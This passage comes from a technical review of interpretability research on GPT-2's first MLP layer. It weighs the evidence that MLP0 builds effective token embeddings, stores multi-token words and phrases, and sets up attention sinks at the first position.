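Their explanation is that the output role dominates early in training. They trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and separately recorded the gradients from the table's two uses, which determine how training adjusts each number. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70 percent of the total gradient size came from the output side. They then trained another copy with the input gradients multiplied by five. By step 10,000, its table was slightly more similar to an input table than an unmodified copy's was (0.222 against 0.216) and slightly less similar to an output table (0.369 against 0.384). These changes are in the predicted direction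 but small for a fivefold increase, and they brought no consistent gain on benchmarks.

Lopardo and colleagues also tested how well a learned linear translation could recover the model's final prediction from its early layers. At the input, the translated prediction differed from the final one by about 9.2 bits of KL divergence in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. They conclude that the first layer of a tied model contributes less effectively to the residual stream. This is compatible with the first layer being unusually important, because the test measures how close the stream is to a prediction. An indispensable first layer would still score badly if it mostly converted the embedding into a form that later layers can use.

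They did not test GPT-2 and had only one training run for each setting. The two OLMo models learned from different versions of their dataset, and later layers may compensate for the early difference. Their results make it plausible that GPT-2's embeddings are shaped more for output than for input, but they don't show that MLP0 corrects this. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because the first layer is also crucial in Pythia, which has separate input and output embeddings.

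### Deleting the original embedding after MLP0

If later layers identify tokens from MLP0's output, GPT-2 should be able to do without the embedding once MLP0 has run. McDougall and colleagues tested this, crediting Ryan Greenblatt with the original finding. At every position, they let layer 0 run as usual and then subtracted eᵢ from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output. Layers 1 to 11, and the final scores, had to work from what was left:

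position vector + output of attention block 0 + output of MLP0

They averaged the loss over the first 1,024 positions of each of 3,000 documents, or about three million predictions. The documents came from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The loss was 3.047 for the intact model and 3.044 with the embeddings deleted. The 2024 version of *Copy Suppression* gives the same figures.

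The improvement is tiny, equivalent to a typical probability about 0.3 percent higher for the correct token, and it matters little whether it is real. The striking result is that the loss on ordinary text didn't rise. The embedding is the model's original record of which token is at each position, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 with that record available to every later block and to the final scores. Removing it would normally do at least some harm, especially as LayerNorm then rescales everything that remains. If the loss had risen sharply, it would have been hard to maintain that later layers rely mainly on MLP0 for the token's identity.

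The experiment removes only the route that carries the embedding around MLP0 to later layers. Attention block 0 and MLP0 both receive the embedding before it is subtracted, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 can do without its embeddings.

The deletion also doesn't show that mᵢ, which depends only on the token, is enough. MLP0 ran normally in this experiment, with the real output of attention block 0 in its input, so its output could have contained information about neighbouring words. The attention output also remained separately in the stream. McDougall and colleagues use the result to justify leaving W_E out of the effective embedding. The result supports that choice, but the experiment doesn't test whether the context can be left out too.

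A less interesting explanation for the result is that MLP0 simply writes a second copy of the embedding into the residual stream. Deleting the original would then be harmless even though MLP0 had completed nothing. The deletion experiment can't rule this out, but another experiment in the same paper counts against it, as the analysis of head L10H7 below shows.

Average loss can also hide changes that cancel. Deleting eᵢ removes its direct push towards repeating the current token, which might improve some predictions, but it also removes an input that some later heads use, which would worsen others. McDougall and colleagues found this kind of cancellation when they ablated the direct effect of a single late head, which improved almost as many predictions as it worsened. KL divergence would have shown how much deleting W_E changed the predictions in total, but only the loss was reported.

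The opposite experiment would be to remove MLP0's output, keep the embedding, and measure the loss on the same documents. Without that measurement, the claim that the model can do without the embedding but not without MLP0 rests on comparing a result on general text with Wang and colleagues' result on sentences about names.

### How a late head finds and suppresses a token

McDougall and colleagues devised the effective embedding to study head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) of GPT-2 small. Earlier work had noticed that this head lowers the score of the right answer in the name task. McDougall and colleagues argue that it mainly performs copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. By their measure, based on KL divergence, this mechanism accounts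 for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on predictions over OpenWebText.

Part of their evidence comes from the model's weights alone. To study what the head writes to the stream, they multiplied three matrices:

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

MLP0(W_E) supplies the vector for the attended token, W_OV maps what the head reads to what it writes, and W_U converts the result into token scores. Their product has one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token whose score might change. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the entry where row and column refer to the same token should be among the lowest in its column. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, it was one of the ten lowest out of 50,257. The tokens the head suppressed least included many function words, such as "of" and "the".

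They checked this on real text from OpenWebText, using cases where the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention. In 78.24 percent of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. This suggests that MLP0(W_E) represents tokens well enough to predict what L10H7 does with them.

The second analysis concerns where the head attends. A head computes an attention score from a query, which depends on the current position, and a key, which depends on the position it might attend to. McDougall and colleagues used a token's output vector from W_U as the query, to represent a position where earlier layers already predict that token. They used a token's effective embedding as the key, to represent a position where the token occurs. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, a token's query matched its own key better than any other token's key. So the head can attend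 from a position where earlier layers predict "love" to a position where "love" occurred.

Tied embeddings make a result like this hard to interpret. If the key had been the raw embedding, the query and key for the same token would have been the same row of the embedding table, apart from LayerNorm adjustments. A head that merely looked for similar vectors would then have scored well without distinguishing a predicted token from one that is present. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with effective embeddings as both query and key. The same-token entries ranked much lower, so L10H7 isn't simply matching similar vectors.

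This comparison also shows that MLP0 does not just copy the embedding. GPT-2 uses one table for both W_E and W_U, so if MLP0(W_E) were a scaled copy of W_E, taking the query from MLP0(W_E) instead of W_U would have made little difference. It made a large difference, so MLP0 must put the token's identity into a form that at least this head treats differently from the original embedding.

The same distinction appears in other heads, such as L3H0, a duplicate-token head that attends from a repeated token to an earlier copy of it. For this head, the match is much better when the query is an effective embedding than when it is an output vector. This makes sense because L3H0 compares two tokens that are both present in the text.

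McDougall and colleagues also ran the attention test on every head in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, again with output vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most lower the right answer's score in that model's name task. The test uses the weights and doesn't require running the name task, so this result is some evidence that GPT-2 Medium also represents tokens through its first MLP. It doesn't show how much ablating that MLP would hurt the model's performance.

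These percentages don't measure how much the effective embedding improves on the raw one, because the comparison changes the query and keeps the key fixed. McDougall and colleagues addressed this more directly on the name task. They took L10H7's real inputs and split the difference between its attention scores for the two names into contributions from each earlier component, which is possible because the score is linear in the key once the query is fixed. On the key side, which represents the names as they occur in the sentence, MLP0 contributed most. So when L10H7 distinguishes "Mary" from "John", it relies more on what MLP0 added at those positions than on the embeddings. The token-only version is a rougher guide to the head's behaviour because it only partly reproduces L10H7's attention on real text.

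### A layer-1 head that needs the embedding as well

A 2025 study of another head in GPT-2 small, L1H5, found that it instead attends to words of the same kind as the current word, but not to other copies of the word itself. At "cat" it attends to "dog" or "horse", and at "red" to "blue" or "green". If the text contains no related word, it attends to the marker at the beginning.

The study measured this behaviour on a shuffled list of colours, animals, numbers and feelings. For each word, it added up the attention that L1H5 gave to the expected positions and took the negative logarithm of the total. The score is the average over all words, and it is lower when the head behaves as described. The study then mean-ablated the components before the head, one at a time, and recomputed the score.

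Ablating the position vectors or attention block 0 had almost no effect. The token embeddings and MLP0 both mattered, and so did the residual path that carries the embedding around MLP0. The head's input was therefore close to the summed version of the effective embedding:

E = W_E + MLP0(W_E)

Position and attention block 0 may have seemed irrelevant partly because of the test. A shuffled list has no phrases or meaningful word order, so attention block 0 has little context to contribute. The test is less likely to explain the finding about the residual path, because the embedding is just as informative in a list as in a sentence.

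To see whether E was enough to explain the head, the study used it to calculate attention scores between tokens without running the model on any text. The score from token i to token j is Eᵢ W_QK Eⱼᵀ, where W_QK is the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. These scores reproduced the head's behaviour. They were high between different tokens in the same category and low between a token and itself. The best matches for "red" were variants of green, blue, yellow and white.

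It is odd for a head to prefer similar tokens but avoid identical ones, since identical vectors are as similar as two vectors can be. The study traced this to the symmetric part of W_QK, which on its own reproduced the pattern. That part can be written as a set of directions pₖ, each with a strength λₖ, so the score a token gives itself is

Σₖ λₖ (pₖ · Eᵢ)²

The squares can't be negative, so a low score must come from negative strengths. Of the 64 strengths, 33 were negative. A token whose vector points along the directions with negative strengths gets a lower score with itself. When the study shrank the negative strengths, tokens attended to themselves more, but the categories remained. On average, scores peaked for pairs of tokens with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, slightly below the value of 1 for identical tokens.

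This seems at first to conflict with the deletion experiment. If L1H5 uses the embedding that bypasses MLP0, subtracting that embedding before layer 1 should disrupt the head. But McDougall and colleagues subtracted it there, and the whole model's loss did not rise.

The two results are compatible because one concerns a single head's attention and the other concerns the average loss. L1H5 is one of 144 heads, and the study did not test how much its attention helps GPT-2 predict text. Even if the head failed completely, the average loss might barely change. Removing the direct effect of L10H7, whose role is well established, raised the loss by only about 0.010. A similar increase from L1H5 could easily be offset by improvements elsewhere, such as a weaker tendency to predict the current token again.

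The replacements also differ, since the L1H5 study used averages and McDougall and colleagues subtracted the whole embedding, including the part common to all tokens. L1H5 may also have unusual requirements. It depends on fine differences in similarity to distinguish "red" from "blue" while treating them as related, and removing eᵢ from the sum could change those differences considerably. A head that only has to recognise a particular name might work with mᵢ alone.

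One could test this directly by subtracting eᵢ from the input of L1H5 only and recording the head's attention score and the model's loss. If the attention pattern broke down but the loss stayed the same, that would resolve the apparent conflict. For now, the deletion experiment supports the claim that GPT-2 small can predict average text without the original embedding after layer 0. It doesn't show that no later component uses the embedding, and L1H5 is a good candidate for one that does.

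## Second view: early MLPs are a memory of words and phrases

"York" refers to one place after "New" and to another after "Duke of". An embedding table can't record the difference because it has only one row per token, and the effective embedding can't either because it also depends on a single token. According to the second view, early MLPs supply this missing information by storing words that the tokenizer has split, names that span several tokens, and common phrases. Ablating MLP0 would then do great damage because it would erase part of the model's vocabulary.

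This view grew out of a general account of what MLPs do at every depth, which researchers later adapted to early layers.

### The key-value account

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe every MLP in a transformer as a memory. Leaving out the biases, they write it as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the input vector and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. In GPT-2, the keys are the rows of W₁ and the values are the columns of W₂, so the MLP formula becomes

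MLP(x) = Σᵢ GELU(kᵢ · LN(x) + b₁ᵢ) · vᵢ + b₂

This view gives new names to the parts of the calculation GPT-2's MLPs always perform. The names come from an earlier design called a neural memory, which computes softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V. The only difference is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a larger weight on one stored item leaves less for the others, while in an MLP any number of neurons can be active at once.

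An invented neuron shows how such a memory could store a name. Suppose that three coordinates of the stream record whether the current token is "York", whether the previous token was "New", and whether the text has just named the city. The neuron has the key (4, 4, 0), a bias of −6 and the value (0, 0, 3). Ignoring LayerNorm, it behaves as follows:

| Text so far | Input | Key · input + bias | Activation | Added to the "city" coordinate |
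|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.95 | 5.86 |
| "Duke of York" | (1, 0, 0) | −2 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| "New Jersey" | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| "the cat" | (0, 0, 0) | −6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neuron is strongly active only when both tokens are present. With a bias of 0, "York" alone would activate it half as much as "New York", so the large negative bias makes it a detector of the pair. The neuron also needs an attention head to first copy "New" to the position of "York". For a neuron in MLP0, only attention block 0 could do that.

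Geva and colleagues wanted to know what real keys respond to. They studied a different model from GPT-2, with 16 layers, which Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer, 160 in all, and computed each key's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. For each key, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, noted any pattern that at least three of them shared, and labelled it shallow (such as a recurring phrase) or semantic (such as a recurring topic).

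The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 0 to 8, where the prefixes for a given key often ended in the same word. One neuron in layer 0 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", whatever the subject. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 9 to 15. A neuron in layer 15 responded to passages about television shows with no obvious shared wording.

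A second test on 1,600 keys supported this. Geva and colleagues deleted the first, the last or a random token from each of a key's top 50 prefixes and measured how much the key's activation changed. Deleting the last token changed activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as expected if upper-layer keys depend less on exact wording.

The evidence about values is much weaker in the lower layers. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings, which turns it into a ranking of possible next tokens. They checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that followed the prefix that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 0 to 9, the tokens almost never matched. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use a different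 vector space from the output embeddings. If so, the values there could still store something useful, but this test can't show what it is.

Their model also had fewer words to assemble from pieces than GPT-2 does, because its vocabulary contained about 270,000 tokens, more than five times as many as GPT-2's. A neuron for "substitutes" in its first layer is evidence of a key for a single word, but only weak evidence about whether GPT-2's first layer joins the pieces of a word.

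### Joining tokens into words and names

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) named the early-layer version of the account "de-tokenization". They trained models with an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. The function multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax value across the layer, which preserves large inputs and suppresses small ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

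Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. The new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 percent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in a 64-layer model.

In Elhage and colleagues' models of 16 to 64 layers, many early neurons responded to words made up of several tokens. One was active on "ing" when it completed "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into "Trend" and "ing". Others distinguished between uses of the same token. Three neurons responded to "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none responded to the English word. Some neurons near the output did the reverse, helping to spell out a word token by token. One was active on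 "st" and promoted "rag", which the model would need to write "stragglers".

These examples show that an MLP can learn phrase neurons, but not that MLP0 in GPT-2 has them. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons early without giving layer numbers. GPT-2 also uses an ordinary activation function, and they write that they had made almost no progress on early neurons in such models, despite considerable effort. They say that the first MLP in particular was one they had hardly begun to understand in any model before this work. They have since added a warning about the evaluation method, because a neuron's strongest activations may be a poor guide to its weaker ones.

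In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia 70M for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound expressions, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose words mean something quite different apart. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of only a few neurons. To make the test strict, they compared each expression with other word pairs that contained one of its two words. For every expression, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from those pairs.

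The same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider range of text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M was active for "prime factors" and for part of "International Covenant". When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those 20 would have taken it for a neuron about German.

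Gurnee and colleagues found that Pythia can identify a phrase from a combination of neurons, even though the phrase usually has no neuron of its own. For example, three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", but each also responded to a different set of other things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

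This arrangement, called superposition, suits phrases particularly well because only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, so the model never has to represent two pairs there at once. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. MLP0 has only 3,072 neurons, but there are about 4.8 billion ways to choose three of them. Most of these trios would interfere with one another if GPT-2 used them all, so MLP0 can't necessarily store that many phrases, but the calculation does show that having few neurons doesn't prevent it from storing many.

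The weights give some independent support. A neuron that detects combinations of tokens should have large input weights and a large negative bias, like the "New York" neuron above. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector and found that the product was far more negative in the early layers than in the others, as they had predicted. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of MLPs use much more superposition than the rest.

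All of this evidence about phrases comes from activations and weights. Gurnee and colleagues also ablated some neurons, but these respond to a whole context, such as French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8 percent in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A similar test for compound words would show whether the model uses the combinations that the probes detect.

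Gurnee and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left layer 0 out of their phrase analysis because Pythia runs each layer's attention block and MLP in parallel on the same input. Pythia's MLP0 therefore receives no information about the previous token and can't recognise a phrase. Their clearest examples come from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. Yet deleting layer 0 is catastrophic in Pythia too, and the loss of a phrase memory in MLP0 can't be the reason.

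GPT-2 could be different, since attention block 0 runs before MLP0, but Lad and colleagues place the joining of tokens just after layer 0 in all the models they discuss, including GPT-2. They call the first of their four stages of processing "detokenization". Their own evidence for this stage is that early layers attend more to the five preceding tokens than later layers do. We would expect this of layers that assemble words, because the pieces of a word are next to each other. But heads attend to nearby tokens for many reasons, and the measurement doesn't show what the MLPs do with the heads' output.

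Deleting any one of the layers where Lad and colleagues think tokens are joined also does little damage to the models. If they are right about where the joining happens, the far greater damage from deleting layer 0 needs another explanation.

Some early neurons respond to single tokens rather than phrases. A 2024 study of Meta's OPT models found many neurons of both kinds in the early layers. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either on or outputs exactly zero, and each of these neurons was on only for a particular token or phrase. The vectors they added promoted likely next tokens, as the key-value account predicts, and also removed information about the token that had activated them. If MLP0 in GPT-2 did the same, that would help explain why McDougall and colleagues could delete the original embedding after layer 0 without raising the loss, because MLP0 would already have replaced much of that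 embedding.

### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, provide the best-known evidence that MLPs in a GPT-2 model store knowledge. They locate the crucial step at an "early site", a term that is easy to misread as referring to MLP0.

They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising and compares three runs:

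- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal states.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The noise has three times the spread of the embeddings themselves, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean residual stream at one position after one layer. The later layers then recompute from there.

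Writing P for the probability of the right answer, the two effects they report are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss, with the peak near layer 15. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The details of such results can depend on how one corrupts the subject, although Meng and colleagues report that theirs held under several kinds of noise.

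So the "early site" is early compared with a second peak in the last layers, at the end of the prompt, but it is about a third of the way through the model and well after MLP0. The 8.7 points also can't be attributed to the MLP in layer 15 alone, because the restored state contains everything that the embedding and the preceding layers added.

To isolate the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration but fixed the output of every later MLP at the restored position to its value from the corrupted run. They call this severing the MLPs. Attention could still carry the restored state to other positions, but that state could no longer change the output of the severed MLPs.

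Severing the MLPs nearly abolished the effect of restoring the lowest layers but hardly changed the effect of restoring higher layers. Severing the attention blocks did not produce this difference between low and high layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling the fact. A clean state from a low layer helps because those MLPs can use it, whereas a state from a higher layer already contains their output.

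This counts against the idea that MLP0 stores facts about the subject. A state restored just after layer 0 contains MLP0's clean output. If MLP0 had already retrieved "Seattle", attention could have carried it to the end of the prompt without the later MLPs.

However, the test has two weaknesses as evidence about MLP0. First, a severed MLP still adds what it computed from the noisy subject, and many more of these MLPs come after a low layer than after a high one, so they can more easily outweigh a state restored at a low layer. The comparison with attention makes it less likely that this explains the whole pattern, but doesn't show how much of it this explains. Second, the lowest states at a subject's last token may contain little about the rest of the name, because attention has had few layers to collect that information. Their small effect could therefore reflect an incomplete subject as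 well as a fact not yet recalled.

Restoration tests only whether one clean state is enough to bring back the answer, so a small effect at layer 0 doesn't mean that MLP0 is unimportant either. MLP0 could be necessary for all 1,000 facts, because it identifies the subject's tokens for the MLPs that recall those facts, and still be far from enough on its own.

Meng and colleagues also changed facts directly. They treat the MLP's output matrix W as a memory whose key k is the whole pattern of neuron activations, not a single neuron, and they note that this differs from Geva and colleagues' account. To make the matrix return a new value v for that key, they set

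Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how activation patterns usually vary, and using it helps keep other memories intact. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time after such an edit, up from 22.2 percent before.

A successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the original fact in that matrix, since the algebra works for almost any W. Ordinary retraining of a single layer did nearly as well on the same measure, at 99.6 percent. Meng and colleagues chose a middle layer because of the tracing results, and conjecture that any MLP in the middle range could store any fact equally well. A similar claim would be implausible for MLP0, since layer 0 can't be swapped even with layer 1.

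### Is each neuron an entry in a memory?

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the key-value account neuron by neuron in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared ordinary neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. The comparison covered five language models, including GPT-2, but the main results are for middle layers of two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

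One measure uses a language model to describe what activates a neuron, then scores how well that description predicts the neuron's activations on new text. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.710 on average, fairly close to the 0.782 for autoencoder features. But neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.679, so training improved the neurons' scores only slightly.

A manual check gave even less favourable results. One of the researchers read the ten texts that most activated each of 50 neurons in the same layer, without knowing which method each example came from. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, eight responded to broader concepts, and 36 had no clear pattern. Of the 50 autoencoder features checked, 35 had no clear pattern.

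Geva and colleagues' students found a pattern for every key, while Ye and colleagues found none for 72 percent of theirs. The two studies used different models, but they also had different standards for what counts as a pattern. Geva and colleagues counted any pattern that appeared in at least 3 of 25 texts, and they found several for a typical key. A neuron shared by many unrelated phrases would produce this result. The two findings are therefore easier to reconcile if the entries of the memory are combinations of neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words.

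Ye and colleagues also tested whether one can separate different attributes of the same thing, such as Japan's continent and its capital. Neurons in later layers tended to score higher. This supports the idea that what MLPs store changes with depth, and it fits the shift from shallow to semantic patterns that Geva and colleagues reported.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tests GPT-2 small itself on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, treating a neuron as active when its output exceeds 0.1. In layer 11, seven neurons are active for most tokens, and an eighth, neuron 2123, is active mainly when those seven are not. One of the seven is active for 78 percent of tokens. A key that matches so much text can hardly stand for a word or phrase. Balogh proposes that the values of such neurons largely cancel one another, and that neuron 2123 signals when they don't.

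Removing all of MLP11 raised perplexity by 43.3 percent at positions where none of the seven neurons was active, and by 10.1 percent where all of them were. Removing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. So even a neuron with a conspicuous pattern can be dispensable, and this MLP's contribution depends on many neurons together. The pattern with a single exceptional neuron did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, so it may be specific to the small model.

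Balogh reports a simpler version of the pattern in layer 0, where neuron 2053 is active for 9 percent of tokens. That neuron and one common neuron are 94 percent mutually exclusive, meaning that both are active in only 6 percent of the cases in which at least one is. If the common neuron were active for three-quarters of tokens, the two would be about 91 percent exclusive even if their activations were unrelated. That is close to the reported figure, so the layer 0 result is weak evidence about how MLP0 works.

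He also fitted the best linear approximation to each MLP. The remainder had an average length of 10.9 for MLP0 and 44.1 for MLP11, and he describes the first four layers as nearly linear for most tokens. A store of phrases should be strongly nonlinear, because a neuron like the "New York" one needs a threshold to respond to the pair but not to either word alone. But later MLPs also write longer vectors, so dividing the remainder's length by the length of each MLP's output would give a fairer comparison.

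### What the view has to specify

Even where the key-value account is correct, it can't by itself explain why MLP0 matters more than other MLPs. Every MLP in GPT-2 small has the same form, so MLP5 is as much a key-value memory as MLP0, yet knocking out MLP5 alone had little effect on the model's performance on the name task.

The description applies even more widely than that. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system. Each step of training adds to the layer's matrix a product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ that the layer received at that step. After training, its output for a new input x is therefore

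W x = W₀ x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

where W₀ is the matrix before training and eₜ includes the learning rate. Every past input acts as a key and every error signal as a value. This is true of the matrices in attention blocks as well, so calling MLP0 a memory identifies nothing special about it. An explanation has to say which keys and values it has, and why the rest of the model needs them so badly.

Defenders of the view can reply that keys in later layers were trained to match a stream that always included the values MLP0 wrote. If MLP0 records that a token is "Mary", or that "York" belongs to "New York", later memories can use that record as part of their own keys. Removing the record would make many of them fail together, whereas removing a later memory loses only what that memory adds. This would also explain why swapping layers 0 and 1 is so harmful, and why values in the lower layers don't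 resemble predictions of the next token, since they would serve as inputs to later keys.

The reply is plausible, but it makes the second view much more like the first. A memory with one entry for each token is the same as the effective embedding. The two views differ only if MLP0's important entries depend on more than one token, and the clearest measurements of MLP0 in GPT-2 small can be explained without such entries. In the name task, the model compares single tokens such as "Mary" and "John", so it has no fragments to join. In the greater-than task, the crucial token is "32", and MLP0 can process its identity without attention block 0. The reversal on the name task therefore supports, at most, a memory of single tokens.

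Phrases might still account for part of the damage on ordinary text, where split words and multi-token names are common. One could measure this by replacing MLP0's output at each position with mᵢ, its output for the token's embedding alone, and comparing how much the loss rises at different kinds of position. If MLP0 stores words and phrases, the loss should rise most just after the last piece of a split word or familiar name, and only a little after single-token words. If it rose equally little everywhere, most of MLP0's contribution to GPT-2's predictions would come from the single-token outputs mᵢ.

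## Third view: the first MLP prepares the first position to absorb attention

The first two views concern what MLP0 does with tokens in general, while the third concerns its effect on the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 small, heads put on average more than half of their attention on this position, whatever token is there. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. If MLP0 helps create the sink, ablating MLP0 could disturb attention throughout the model, even at positions whose own tokens later layers could still identify.

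### Why a head may need a sink

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. For a head that attends to earlier copies of the current name, there is usually no earlier copy, but the head must still distribute all its weight among the available positions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 20 positions an attention score of 0. Softmax assigns each a weight of 0.05, and the head adds the average of 20 irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. Now add a position that always scores 4, which takes most of the attention when no other position matches. Its weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + 20), or 0.73, and the other 20 share the remaining 0.27. If one of those 20 matches and scores 7, the matching position's weight rises to 0.94.

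This works only if attending to the first position does little harm. Dial (2025) found in *the curious case of the bos token* that in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the value vector at the first position is much shorter than those at later positions, so a head that attends there adds little to the residual stream. Dial speculates that the attention sink exists because transformers have no clean way to let a head do nothing.

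Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, give a slightly different account. In LLaMA2-7B, they found that the sink positions contribute nearly the same vector to a layer's attention output at every later position and across different texts. They conclude that the model uses its sinks to add a constant. In both accounts, what a head gets from the sink depends little on the text.

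### Massive activations

Sun and colleagues also found that sink positions have a few extremely large entries in the residual stream, which they call massive activations. They loosely define an entry as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for that layer's output. In one LLaMA2-7B example, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Some models have massive activations at full stops or line breaks, but GPT-2 has them only at the first position. Dial found that coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at that position in GPT-2 small.

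LayerNorm turns such a vector into a nearly constant one. If one of 768 entries has the value M and the others are negligible, the standard deviation is about M/√768. Dividing by it reduces the large entry to about √768, or 28, however large M is, and shrinks the others towards zero. An entry of 3,000 shrinks by a factor of about 108, close to the factor of roughly 100 that Dial measured. The result contains almost no information about the first word, so each head computes nearly the same key for the first position in every text.

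Dial then increased coordinate 447 slightly at the first position, just after normalization. In layers 4 to 11, attention to that position rose for 99.9 percent of the pairs of a head and a later position.

### How MLP0 contributes to the sink in GPT-2 small

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace the sink back to MLP0. Their account starts from the formula for an attention score. Let xᵢ be the input to a head at the position it attends from, and xⱼ the input at a position it might attend to. GPT-2 computes the query as W_Q xᵢ + b_Q and the key as W_K xⱼ + b_K, where b_Q and b_K are learned constants called biases. Apart from a constant scale, the score is the dot product of the two:

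(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K xⱼ) + b_Q · b_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The first compares the contents of the two positions. The remaining term,

Δⱼ = b_Q · (W_K xⱼ),

doesn't depend on i at all. A position with a large Δⱼ attracts attention from everywhere, regardless of what the head is looking for. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that Δ was far larger at position 0 than elsewhere in layers 3 to 10. They left out the first three layers and the last because sinks are weaker there.

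To explain why Δ₀ is so large, they define the effective positional encoding of position i as

EPEᵢ = pᵢ + MLP0(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is that position's vector. This is the positional counterpart of the summed version of the effective token embedding. It describes what the position vector alone would contribute to the stream after MLP0, without a token or attention block 0.

A real input also contains a token, and because MLP0 is nonlinear, its output may not be a simple sum of token and position contributions. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked this by computing MLP0's output plus its input for each token, with and without the position vector. At position 0, the difference pointed in almost the same direction as EPE₀, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. When they repeated the comparison for the whole first layer, including normalization and attention, the median similarity fell to 0.76. The directions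 are still clearly similar but about 40 degrees apart, so EPE₀ is only a rough guide to what the whole layer does with the position vector.

EPE₀ has three extreme coordinates, 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Later heads are especially sensitive to these coordinates because they have much larger weights than the others in the product of b_Q and W_K, which determines how much each coordinate of the stream adds to Δ. When Ran-Milo and colleagues multiplied the effective positional encodings by each head's key weights, the result for position 0 aligned strongly with the query bias, while the results for other positions pointed away from it. Most heads therefore give a text's first position a high score before comparing any content.

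### Testing the mechanism

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the account on 100 film reviews, 100 mathematics problems and 100 code samples, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to position 0, averaged over all heads in layers 3 to 10. If heads attended equally to every available position, this average would be about 0.034.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to position 0 |
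|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Position vector 0 replaced with position vector 1 | 0.017 |
| EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 swapped in MLP0's output | 0.035 |
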